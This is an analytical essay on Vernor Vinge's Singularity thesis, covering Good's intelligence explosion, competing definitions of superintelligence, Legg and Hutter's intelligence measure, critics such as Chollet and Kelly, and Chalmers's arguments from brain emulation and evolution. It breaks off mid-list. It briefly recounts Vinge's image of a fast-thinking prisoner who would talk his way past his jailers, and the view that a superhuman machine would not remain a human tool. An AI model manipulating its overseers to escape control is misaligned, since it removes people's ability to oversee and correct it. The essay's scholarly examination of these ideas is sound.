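# Whether machines can surpass humans in every aspect of intelligence, and whether only a physical catastrophe could stop it

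## What Vinge claimed

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction novelist who argued that technology would soon produce minds greater than human ones, an event he called the technological Singularity. He taught at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full-time, according to Norwescon (2009), a convention where he was guest of honour. By Stanford Medicine's count, his fiction won five Hugo Awards, the main prize in the genre.

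Vinge took the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics, where it means a place where the usual rules stop holding. Vinge (2005) explained in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* that he meant only that what lies beyond is harder to know or predict, not that anything becomes infinite. He suggested the term on a conference panel in 1982, and in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* he dates his first printed piece on the subject to January 1983, in the magazine *Omni*. The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but he seems to have meant the acceleration of ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential.

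In July 2012 the website Singularity Hub published an article based on an interview with Vinge. It contains two separate ideas: that technology could create, or turn people into, beings who surpass humans in every intellectual respect, and that perhaps only "an extreme physical catastrophe" could stop this. The wording about catastrophe, including the "perhaps", is the interviewer's paraphrase.

The idea that machines can surpass humans in every aspect of intelligence is close to a sentence Vinge used for years. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, his notes for a talk to the Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking, Vinge (2007) wrote that "it seems plausible" that with technology people could fairly soon "create (or become) creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". Vinge (2010) opened a talk at a conference on applied AI with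 the same sentence. The sentence did not mention catastrophe in either talk.

In 2007, Vinge called the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future". This compares it only with other futures in which no catastrophe happens, so it leaves the overall probability open. Someone who gave catastrophe a 60 per cent chance, the Singularity 25 per cent and all other futures combined 15 per cent could agree with Vinge's statement and still think the Singularity would probably not happen. Vinge gave no such numbers, but he called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing" in September 2005. A few months earlier, in *Hardware Trends and Software Futures* (2005), he had told an audience of programmers not to buy "a single grand projection" and had presented the Singularity as one of four scenarios.

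Other people's summaries tend to omit these qualifications. In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Brand's summary of the 2007 talk, he reported that Vinge still believed a Singularity in the next few decades was "the most likely outcome". This leaves out the word "non-catastrophic", and with it Vinge's allowance for disaster. Vinge may have spoken more loosely than he wrote, though in his notes he flags the point specifically for readers who come across the talk out of context.

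### The paper of 1993

Vinge's fullest statement of his view, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), is much less guarded. In the abstract of this paper, written for a NASA symposium, he claimed that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), appeared in the *Whole Earth Review*.

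Vinge listed four routes to the event:

- Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- The interface between people and computers becomes so close that one could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Later he added another, Digital Gaia, in which the world's embedded microprocessors are networked together and become a superhuman being. Vinge thought the breadth of the list was one of the strongest arguments for expecting the Singularity, since hundreds of thousands of researchers were working on some part of it, many without knowing they were part of such an effort.

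Vinge wrote "create (or become)", so either possibility would make his sentence true. If biologists raised human intelligence far beyond its present range and no computer ever came near it, his sentence would hold, but the claim that machines can surpass people would not. Similarly, a proof that computers cannot think would rule out the first route on the list but leave the biological one open.

Vinge based his date on hardware progress, because the first three routes depend on better computers and computers had improved at a steady rate for decades. AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years, so he gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He stood by those dates in 2010. In *Who's Afraid of First Movers?* (2012), he was franker about their basis. He said that at least half of a good reason for dating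 the Singularity came from combining the trend in computing power with an estimate of the brain's computing power, but he called both numbers "highly dubious", and nobody had a good idea of the software either.

To explain why the change would be so large, Vinge quoted the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same in turn. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Vinge had reached much the same idea separately, and told an interviewer that he probably did not find Good's paper until the 1990s. Good began the paper by declaring that human survival depends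 on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vinge drew a darker conclusion, that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Good's definition leaves open how a machine would surpass humans. Vinge distinguished two ways, and the difference matters for the word "every". Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs faster. His example was a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, and so lives through nearly two years in each minute of their time. Vinge had little doubt that such a prisoner would talk his way out. Strong superhumanity is a mind that is better, not just faster. Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like. Instead, he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life, and he evidently thought it would not.

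The comparison is persuasive about dogs, but several of Vinge's critics doubted that anything could be as far beyond people's understanding as people are beyond a dog's. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson collected comments from thirteen people, along with Vinge's answers. Hanson himself argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, if slowly. Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against this, only an intuition. He also allowed that a superhuman mind might be something like a person with extraordinarily good intuition, which is much easier to picture than the unknowable beings of the 1993 paper.

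Vinge's central claim about stopping the Singularity comes from the same paper: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He wrote that even if every government in the world were in deadly fear of it, work towards it would continue, because anyone who held back would lose out to those who did not. Taken literally, the quoted sentence is a stronger claim than the interviewer's 2012 paraphrase, because it makes no exception, even for catastrophe.

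### What he thought might prevent it

Vinge acknowledged in 1993 that the Singularity might never come, but he gave only reasons it might be impossible and did not mention war or any other disaster. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against machine minds. Some participants at a 1992 workshop suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most people believed, in which case the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware performance would then level off, and no machine would ever "wake up".

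Five years later, Vinge responded to Anders Sandberg, a commentator in Hanson's collection who had raised the possibility of physical catastrophe. Vinge said that nuclear and similar weapons remained a serious danger, but he still thought, as Sandberg did, that such destruction "would probably have little effect on the tech progress we are seeing".

By 2007 the order had changed. Mike Godwin, interviewing him for Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, asked what kinds of things might keep the Singularity from happening, and Vinge gave three, from the most likely to the least:

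1. Physical disasters, above all a nuclear war between states.
2. A failure of understanding: however powerful the hardware, people never figure out how to "connect the parts". Vinge thought most serious scepticism came down to this.
3. A mistake about the brain. If neurons compute much more than the usual estimates allow, machines are much further behind than they look.

This is a weaker position than "only a catastrophe could stop it". Catastrophe is the first of three entries on the list, and the other two describe a world in which the Singularity fails to arrive even though nothing terrible happens. Vinge took that possibility seriously enough to spend most of his 2007 talk on it. He was also milder about deliberate prevention than in 1993. He told Reason that, except for their power to blow up the world, governments "would have a very hard time blocking the Singularity", which leaves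 them some chance of doing so.

Vinge's list is consistent with "if it can happen, it will" if "can" means that people, given time, are able to work out how to build such a machine. The second and third entries are then reasons to doubt that the Singularity is possible, and only disaster could prevent a possible one. If "can" means only that the laws of nature permit such a machine, the list contradicts the slogan, because people might never learn to connect the parts, and something possible would then go unbuilt forever without any catastrophe. Vinge never spelled out which he meant, but the first reading fits what he wrote much better.

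Vinge came closest to making the claim himself in an undated interview with Richard Marshall for *3:AM Magazine*. The interview probably dates from 2011 or soon after, because Vinge calls *The Children of the Sky* his most recent novel, and *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* (Ottinger, 2011) gives that book's publication date as October 2011. Vinge told Marshall that his 1993 paper should have made the point that unrelated disasters could derail the progress it described, and that a large nuclear war could be a "show stopper". Asked why he did not favour trying to stop the Singularity, he answered that if the technology is possible, no tyranny could stop it. He said better computing is such a gain for almost everything people do that only "nuclear war or equivalent end-of-civilization events" could stop or slow it.

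So the 2012 interviewer did not invent the idea, but the paraphrase omits Vinge's condition, "assuming the technology of the Singularity is possible". Without it, a claim about what could stop a technology can sound like a promise that the technology will arrive. Vinge also claimed more than the paraphrase does, since "stop or slow" rules out delays as well. That part is much easier to refute, because a single law or shortage that delayed the field by a few years would disprove it.

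Vinge was not entirely consistent even on this point. When Marshall asked whether people with enhanced intelligence might shut the machines down each time they began to look dangerous, Vinge replied that this "might be possible", though very difficult. He had also long been wary of his own enthusiasm on the subject. In 1998, replying to a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who held that the Singularity was both good and close to inevitable, Vinge wrote that he wanted to say yes, but noted that many successful ideologies had made the same two claims, whether or not they were true.

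### Two claims and their premises

Vinge's statements, then, contain two propositions that call for different evidence. The possibility claim is that machines can be built that surpass humans in every aspect of intelligence. It is narrower than Vinge's own formula, because it leaves out enhanced people, and it gives no date. It needs four premises:

1. Nothing in human intelligence depends on living tissue, or on some process that no machine could carry out.
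2. People can discover how to build such a machine, using hardware they are able to make and pay for.
3. Improvement does not stop at the human level. Vinge treated this as nearly automatic: if a machine can equal a person, he had "little doubt" that people could soon build a better one.
4. The improvement reaches every aspect of intelligence. Greater speed, or mastery of a long list of subjects, would not be enough.

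The only-catastrophe claim is that, if all this is possible, nothing short of an extreme physical catastrophe would stop it. Someone can accept the possibility claim and reject this one, for instance by thinking that governments could agree on a ban and keep it. To stop, here, has to mean a permanent stop, after which progress never resumes; otherwise every delay would count as a counterexample. The premises are these:

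1. Restraint, meaning a deliberate decision not to develop a technology that could be developed, always fails in the end, because someone somewhere gains too much by going ahead.
2. Progress does not come to a permanent halt by itself, through lack of money, demand or interest, while the goal is still within reach.
3. Some physical catastrophe could bring about a permanent stop and not merely a delay. Strictly speaking the claim could be true without this, since "nothing short of a catastrophe" leaves open whether a catastrophe would be enough. But Vinge plainly thought by 2007 that a large enough war would be, and in 1998 he had thought that such destruction would make little difference.

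## What surpassing humans in every aspect would mean

The last premise of the possibility claim, that the improvement reaches every aspect of intelligence, is stronger than it seems, because a single exception would make it false. If a machine outdid everyone at mathematics, law and medicine, but some people were still better at calming a frightened child, the claim would fail as worded (assuming that calming a child takes intelligence, which is debatable). Much of the dispute over whether machines can surpass humans is therefore about what "every" covers.

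Definitions of superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person across the whole range of intellectual work, differ on whether it must surpass humans in every aspect. Good's definition requires a machine to surpass the cleverest people at all intellectual activities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, requires only that it greatly exceed people in "virtually all domains of interest". This wording allows a few exceptions and the omission of domains nobody cares about.

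### Four readings of "every"

It also matters which humans the machine has to beat, and whether it has to beat them at each task or only overall. "Surpasses humans" can mean at least four things:

1. The machine is better than a typical person at each task.
2. The machine is better than the best person at each task, who will usually be a different person each time.
3. The machine is better on average, across all the tasks together.
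4. The machine is better than large organisations of people.

Suppose a machine's scores on five abilities, as multiples of the best human's, are 10, 3, 1.2, 0.9 and 5. The average is about 4, so the machine is far ahead on the third reading. It fails on the second, because the best person still beats it on the fourth ability. It passes on the first if a typical person scores below 90 per cent of the best on that ability, which is likely.

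Changing the weights hardly helps. The average drops below 1 only if the fourth ability gets more than 97 per cent of the weight, with the rest split equally among the other four. An average can also be high despite much worse gaps. A machine that scored 100 on one ability and 0.1 on the other four would average about 20, though it might well be worse than a typical person at those four. And averaging requires scores on a common scale, but it is not clear what it would mean to write a novel three times as well as the best novelist. The first two readings only require judging which of two performances is better.

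The fourth reading is the standard in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). The report uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is close to the first reading. It uses "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. For example, an ASI should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain.

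The experts in this comparison are limited to the technology of 2010. People become more capable as their tools improve, so the human level rises over time. Without a cut-off, a group of experts could in principle match any machine by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

DeepMind's standard requires a machine to beat a much stronger opponent than Good's does, but only at "virtually all" tasks rather than all of them. A machine that beat every organisation at 499 out of 500 tasks, but lost to one gifted person at the remaining one, would presumably meet DeepMind's standard but not Good's.

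Good's argument may nevertheless require a machine that surpasses large organizations rather than only individuals. His intelligence explosion depends on a machine that is better than people at design, and large companies, not single engineers, design modern computer chips. A machine that beat each engineer might still do worse than the company. The company might not keep that advantage for long, since people can copy software, and Genewein and colleagues allow for one superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel.

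### A single score for intelligence

The average in the example depended on someone's choice of five abilities. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also among the authors of the DeepMind report, had earlier tried to avoid any such choice. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter compared definitions by psychologists and other experts and took the common core to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

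$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning anything that chooses actions on the basis of what has happened so far. A person pushing buttons would count.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game of chess. It answers each action with an observation and a reward, and so it also fixes the goal.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
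- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum of all these weighted rewards, is the agent's universal intelligence.

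The environments are weighted because there are infinitely many of them, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would be scored as wrong on an intelligence test.

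A high score does not imply superiority at every task, because $\Upsilon$ is a weighted total, so a lead in one environment can make up for a failure in another. Suppose two agents perform equally well in all but two environments. In a 10-bit environment, with a weight of 1/1,024, the first collects 0.01 more reward than the second. In a 20-bit environment, with a weight of about one in a million, the second collects the full reward and the first collects nothing. The first agent still has the higher score, because its 0.01 lead counts for about ten times as much as its complete failure.

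Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, can only play chess. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score lower on their measure of intelligence than a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. The basic program can pick up easy patterns in a great many environments, although it would almost certainly lose to Deep Blue at chess.

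Even the highest possible score is not enough. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, has that score, but Genewein and colleagues point out that it does not get the highest reward in every individual environment. One of Legg and Hutter's examples helps to show why no agent could. A man lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note, so after a dozen rounds a sensible player says yes every time. But the players do not know that he will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A player not clever enough to notice the pattern may say no and survive. In the same game without the gun, the best thirteenth answer is yes. The two games are identical until that answer, so no player can be sure of giving the best answer in both.

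If "every task" meant every task a computer could set, the claim that machines can surpass humans at all of them would be false for a fairly trivial reason. The claim is worth arguing about only if it is about abilities people have and how well they can expect to do with them, ignoring lucky wins in rare cases.

The measure has other problems. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward". The ranking of agents can also change with the programming language used to measure program length. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

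Legg and Hutter did not know how well a human would score on their intelligence measure, $\Upsilon$. Much of the brain is specialised for human senses, so they wondered whether people would do much better than some existing learning algorithms. If people would not, a machine could outscore them on $\Upsilon$ and still be worse at most of what they do every day.

### Whether there is one thing to exceed

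Some critics think the problem goes beyond the choice of measure, because there is no general intelligence for a machine to exceed. The AI researcher François Chollet argued this in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). In his summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, the brain is one part of a larger system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. He thought a human baby's brain placed in an octopus's body would most likely fail to control it and soon die, because human brains are specialised from birth for human lives.

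Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argued similarly in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He said that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and that a squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, and predicted that machines would exceed people in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He pointed out that after two hundred years of industry, still no single machine beats an average person at everything physical.

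These two conclusions are hard to reconcile. "Do all we do better" is a clear description of something smarter than humans, and Kelly has to understand it to predict that it will not happen. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, makes a related point about baseball. Playing center field takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills, yet every major-league center fielder is better at it than the post's author because he is better at each skill.

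In the most careful version of the objection, Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any attempt to reduce intelligence to one number is arbitrary: one model might give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally plausible model would give something very different. This objection applies to Good's intelligence explosion if the explosion means a steeply rising curve of intelligence, because such a curve needs a single quantity to plot. It also applies to the third reading of "every". It does not apply to the second reading, which uses no weights, because someone who is ahead in every component is ahead whatever weight each component gets.

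A reader of the Princeton blog objected that nobody has a list of the skills that make up intelligence, as people do for playing center field. That is a fair point about mental components, but people can compare performances at tasks without knowing which components produce them.

The more abilities the claim covers, the harder it is to satisfy. If a machine had a 99 per cent chance of being ahead of people on each of 100 abilities, and the chances were independent, it would have only about a 37 per cent chance of being ahead on all of them. The chances are surely not independent, since some improvements help with many tasks at once. Still, Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably stay better at some things as long as the architecture of machines differs from that of people. Test results can count for or against this prediction.

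### Whether humans are general

The most recent version of the objection applies it to humans. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that people seem general only because they judge generality by what people can do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely considered the greatest chess player ever. He is bad at chess compared with a modern chess program, and seems good only because other people are much worse.

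Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had disputed this view of humans in December 2025. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, he said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in all computable environments. He argued that brains are general in the sense that they can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that this is far from obvious and, even if true, irrelevant. In their view, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems with the time, memory and attention they actually have, and feel general because they cannot perceive their blind spots.

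Goldfeder and colleagues seem right that ability without limits on time shows little. Legg and Hutter had observed that solving a problem in the very long run may take hardly any intelligence, since trying a vast number of solutions might eventually work. But being able to solve only a tiny sliver of possible problems is less of a defect than it sounds, because most of them have no pattern that anyone could learn or would want to.

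The claim that machines can surpass humans in every aspect of intelligence hardly depends on which side of this exchange is right. If humans are specialists, a machine has fewer things to beat them at, and Carlsen's case suggests that the best human performance can be far below what is possible.

A general machine could surpass humans in every aspect of intelligence even if a specialist machine beat it at each task. It could lose every game to the best chess program, for example, and still beat Magnus Carlsen. This answers a possible objection from Goldfeder and colleagues, who argue that a specialist will beat a generalist because resources are finite. As they put it, the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. Kelly makes the same point about trade-offs in engineering.

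Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, proposed in place of general intelligence, is close to the possibility claim. It is defined as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. It need not exceed humans at all of these tasks at once, since learning one might mean losing some ability at another. Vinge's formula seems to require superiority at everything at once. A set of copies, each trained for a different task, would roughly meet that requirement in practice, if the whole set counts as one machine.

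The objection refutes one version of the claim, in which intelligence is a single quantity and machines pass the human level on a particular day. It also undermines the inference from a high IQ score to ability at everything else. But it does not rule out a machine that is better than people at each thing they do. Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a kind of superpower. MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that this is how a human would look to a chimpanzee. Human brains are specialised and depend heavily on culture, yet people still outdo chimpanzees at nearly every intellectual task.

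Chollet's point about culture affects which humans to compare the machine with. If much of human intelligence lies in libraries, tools and other people, then beating one person without access to them is a modest achievement, and DeepMind's comparison with large organisations seems the more serious test.

### Consciousness, feeling and bodily skill

Most of the writers who define machine intelligence leave out consciousness. Legg and Hutter hold that consciousness, emotion and creativity matter only to the extent that they measurably affect performance, as they expect creativity would. They say the same about understanding in reply to the philosopher John Searle. Goldfeder and colleagues mention the opposing view, that a machine without subjective experience would only simulate intelligence, but set it aside because it offers no test.

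Someone who counts consciousness as an aspect of intelligence can reject the claim that machines could surpass humans in every aspect, however well machines perform. Vinge's wording doesn't settle whether consciousness counts. The first of his routes to superhuman intelligence involved computers that are "awake", but the sentence he used for years mentions only intellectual and creative dimensions. But little of what he and Good predicted depends on consciousness, because a machine that designs better machines does so whether or not it is aware of anything.

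Having emotions is different from dealing with them. The psychologist Howard Gardner included understanding oneself and others in his list of "multiple intelligences", and Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that responding to emotional cues takes intelligence. A machine could notice that someone is grieving and find the right words without feeling grief.

Bodily skill is the hardest case to classify. Gardner counted it as an intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also include grasping with five fingers and picking out objects in a cluttered scene, since both take very complex processing. Goldfeder and colleagues object that Hassabis's definition of general intelligence, which refers to cognitive tasks, seems to leave out physical ones such as walking. DeepMind's report uses cognitive tasks as its standard for AGI but all human activity for superintelligence, and it makes no forecasts about robotics.

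One can reasonably count the control of a body as intelligence and the body itself as equipment. A surgeon who operates through remote-controlled arms supplies only the control, so a fair test would give a machine the same arms. If the machine then did worse than the surgeon, the gap would be in its intelligence, but if nobody had yet built arms good enough for the operation, that would be an engineering problem.

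## The argument that machines could match and then exceed the brain

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) used numbered premises to argue that machines could surpass people, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. Uziel Awret (2012), in his *Introduction* to a journal issue of responses, called the paper the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the idea.

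The argument has three steps. First, people will build a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. Second, they will extend it into one more intelligent than any human. Third, that machine will lead to another that is as far beyond the cleverest person as the cleverest person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He qualified all three with the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a war or a ban, that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems.

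The possibility claim depends only on the first two steps, because a machine more intelligent than every person has surpassed humans even if it never gets as far ahead of people as people are of mice. The third step, Good's intelligence explosion, could fail if returns to intelligence diminish.

### Emulating a brain

To emulate a brain is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce, approximately, how it behaves. Chalmers used this idea in his main argument for the first step:

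1. The human brain is a machine, in the sense of a complex system whose parts follow laws and interact according to laws.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If they do, the result will be human-level AI.

The third premise is nearly true by definition, since Chalmers judged intelligence by behaviour alone. The first has strong support from biology, where every organ seems to be a machine of this kind, but nobody has proved it. An opponent could argue that a nonphysical process affects what the brain does and that no machine could reproduce the effect. Chalmers is sympathetic to the view that consciousness is not physical, but he saw little evidence for this much stronger claim. He still did not consider the matter "entirely settled".

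The second premise claims both that physics allows such a simulation and that people will manage to carry one out. The usual support for the first claim is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. In 1936 the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately proposed that a simple idealised computer, the Turing machine, can calculate anything that a person could calculate by following a fixed procedure. Their thesis does not mention brains or any other physical object. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a much broader principle, that a single universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system". *Simulation Quantization* (2014) takes "finitely realizable" to cover systems that someone could construct in a laboratory. "Perfectly" means that, given the same inputs, the computer produces the same outputs as the system with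 the same probabilities.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical work, sets out how the argument extends to the brain but denies that this counts against its own thesis. The reasoning is that the brain is a finitely realizable physical system and physical laws govern how it changes over time, so a universal computer can simulate it. Treating the brain as finitely realizable is an extra assumption, since nobody has built one in a laboratory, but it is a mild one because the brain is a finite object made of ordinary matter.

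Deutsch's principle is a conjecture that needs its own evidence, even though nearly all computer scientists accept the older thesis of Church and Turing. *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory* warns that people often conflate the older thesis, which is about calculation, with claims about what physical systems can compute. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* argues that Deutsch was mistaken to think his principle underlies the older thesis.

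There is some evidence for the principle that computers can simulate any physical process. *Quantum gravity computers* points to the many processes that people already simulate successfully, such as the flow of air around cars and the behaviour of bridges that haven't been built yet. These successes are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because engineers mostly simulate what they have found they can simulate. Genewein and colleagues describe a version of the principle as a widely accepted conjecture. They name Roger Penrose as a dissenter, since he has proposed that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer could reproduce.

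Whether the principle holds also depends on the kind of computer. Deutsch showed that a Turing machine cannot strictly satisfy it for quantum systems, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives a looser version, in which the simulation only has to be approximate, to any chosen accuracy, and adds that Turing machines can simulate quantum computers but need exponentially more time. If each extra particle doubled the work, for example, 50 extra particles would multiply it by about a thousand million million. A simulation that followed every particle in a brain might therefore be possible in principle but far too slow to be practical. Emulation in Chalmers's sense requires much less, because only the behaviour has to match, and only approximately.

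His argument could hold even if Deutsch's principle fails. If Penrose is right, the matter in a brain does something no ordinary computer can do, but engineers might be able to build a device that does it too. That device would still be a machine, though not a computer in the usual sense.

None of this shows that anyone will emulate a brain. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers guessed that by the end of this century people would be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well. He allowed a second century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" were not science. He was also a little sceptical of Sandberg and Bostrom's earlier suggestion that emulation might be possible within decades.

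According to Awret, the critic Francis Heylighen considers the brain inseparable from its environment. The argument answers such objections by allowing for the brain's surroundings. If he is right, people would have to simulate the environment too, which would take more computing power but would not change the reasoning.

The emulation argument makes a strong case that the laws of nature permit a machine equal to a person. It gives less reason to think that people can work out how to build one, which Vinge's slogan seems to require. It does weaken his doubt that anyone would ever learn to connect the parts, because someone emulating a brain could copy the connections without understanding why they work. Chalmers expected that the theory could come later, from experiments on the emulation. But people would still have to find out which details of a neuron matter.

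### What evolution managed without a plan

Chalmers's second argument starts from a process that has already produced human-level intelligence:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without a miracle.
2. If evolution could do that, people can produce human-level AI.

The second premise rests on the reasoning that evolution worked without intelligence or foresight, while engineers have both and so ought to be able to achieve the same result much faster. Biologists have established most of the first premise, but they have not established that evolution succeeded without extraordinary luck. Chalmers listed such luck as one possible ground for rejecting the argument.

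Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explained in their commentary why luck is so hard to rule out. Even if intelligent life arose on only one planet in a trillion, anyone able to ask how likely it was would live on one of those planets. People would therefore observe that intelligence had evolved on their planet whether that was easy or almost impossible.

One reply is that some intelligence evolved separately in octopuses, whose line split from the human one long before either had much of a brain. Chalmers agreed with Shulman and Bostrom that such cases are evidence that intelligence evolves easily. But octopuses are far below human level, so the evidence covers only part of the evolution of human-level intelligence. Chalmers also had some sympathy for the "self-indication assumption", a disputed principle of probability that favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because there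 would then be many more intelligent beings one could have been. Still, he found the doubts serious enough to make the evolution argument secondary and base the first step mainly on emulation.

The luck involved in the evolution of human intelligence matters mostly to people who want to rerun evolution on a computer. Even if it took a trillion planets to produce one species with human brains, those brains now exist. Engineers can study them, imitate them, or train machines on what people write, without the lucky event happening again.

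### From equal to greater

Vinge said there was "little doubt" that people could soon improve on a machine that equals a person. Chalmers tried to explain why. He called a method of creating intelligence *extendible* if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. His extension premise, that human-level AI will soon lead to AI above the human level, rests on three claims: an extendible method will produce the first human-level AI, people will soon be able to extend that method, and the extended method will produce a machine more intelligent than any human. He pointed out that the last two follow from the definition, so the argument depends on the first.

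Some methods of creating intelligence are clearly not extendible. Reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but, as Chalmers remarked, better sex would not make the babies geniuses. Brain emulation has the same problem, because a more accurate emulation of someone is only more like that person. Writing a program, training a machine on examples, and evolving a population of programs all seem extendible, because people can usually improve the program, the learning algorithm or the selection process and run it again.

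This creates some tension between his two steps. Emulation is his best argument that machines can equal people, but emulation alone does not take them further. Chalmers thought people could run emulations on faster hardware, modify them to be more intelligent, or use them to learn how thinking works, and so find a method that can be extended to produce greater intelligence. That seems plausible, but it is a prediction about research and does not follow from the premises.

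The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that a small, finite extension is enough. This is right if the first human-level machine already equals the cleverest people. But in his first step Chalmers claims only that a machine will be as intelligent as the average person, so the extension has to cover the whole distance from the average person to the cleverest before machines can surpass all humans.

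Chalmers found three other possible objections unlikely: that human intelligence is the highest there can be, that it is a peak from which no easy path leads upward, and that people can create intelligence only up to exactly their own level. Evolution reached human intelligence only recently, and it would be a strange coincidence if it had stopped at a limit set by physics or mathematics.

Machine learning is harder to classify when the machine learns from people. A system that only learned to predict human writing more and more accurately would in one respect resemble an emulation, because perfect prediction would make it write like people and no better. Genewein and colleagues discuss a related worry, the "abstraction barrier", which is their co-author Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis that machines trained mainly on human concepts may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. They think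 a modern AI model trained on the usual vast quantity of text, but with only the science known before Newton, would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity.

They are probably right, but no single person in 1650 could have done it either. People needed more than two centuries, generations of scientists and many new observations to get from Newton's physics to Einstein's. A fair test would let the machine make observations too.

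At least one kind of learning plainly does not stop at the human level. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. At each stage it searched ahead to find better moves than it would have picked without searching, then trained itself to pick those moves without a search, which made the next search better. This is an extendible method in Chalmers's sense. But AlphaZero could always find out who had won. In physics or medicine, finding out whether an idea is right often requires an experiment, which can go only as fast as the natural process it studies.

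### The advantages of digital minds

A machine could also pull ahead of people without being any cleverer, because digital minds have practical advantages over brains. Genewein and colleagues list six, all of which grow with additional computing power:

- **Input and output.** Existing language models can take in several books within seconds.
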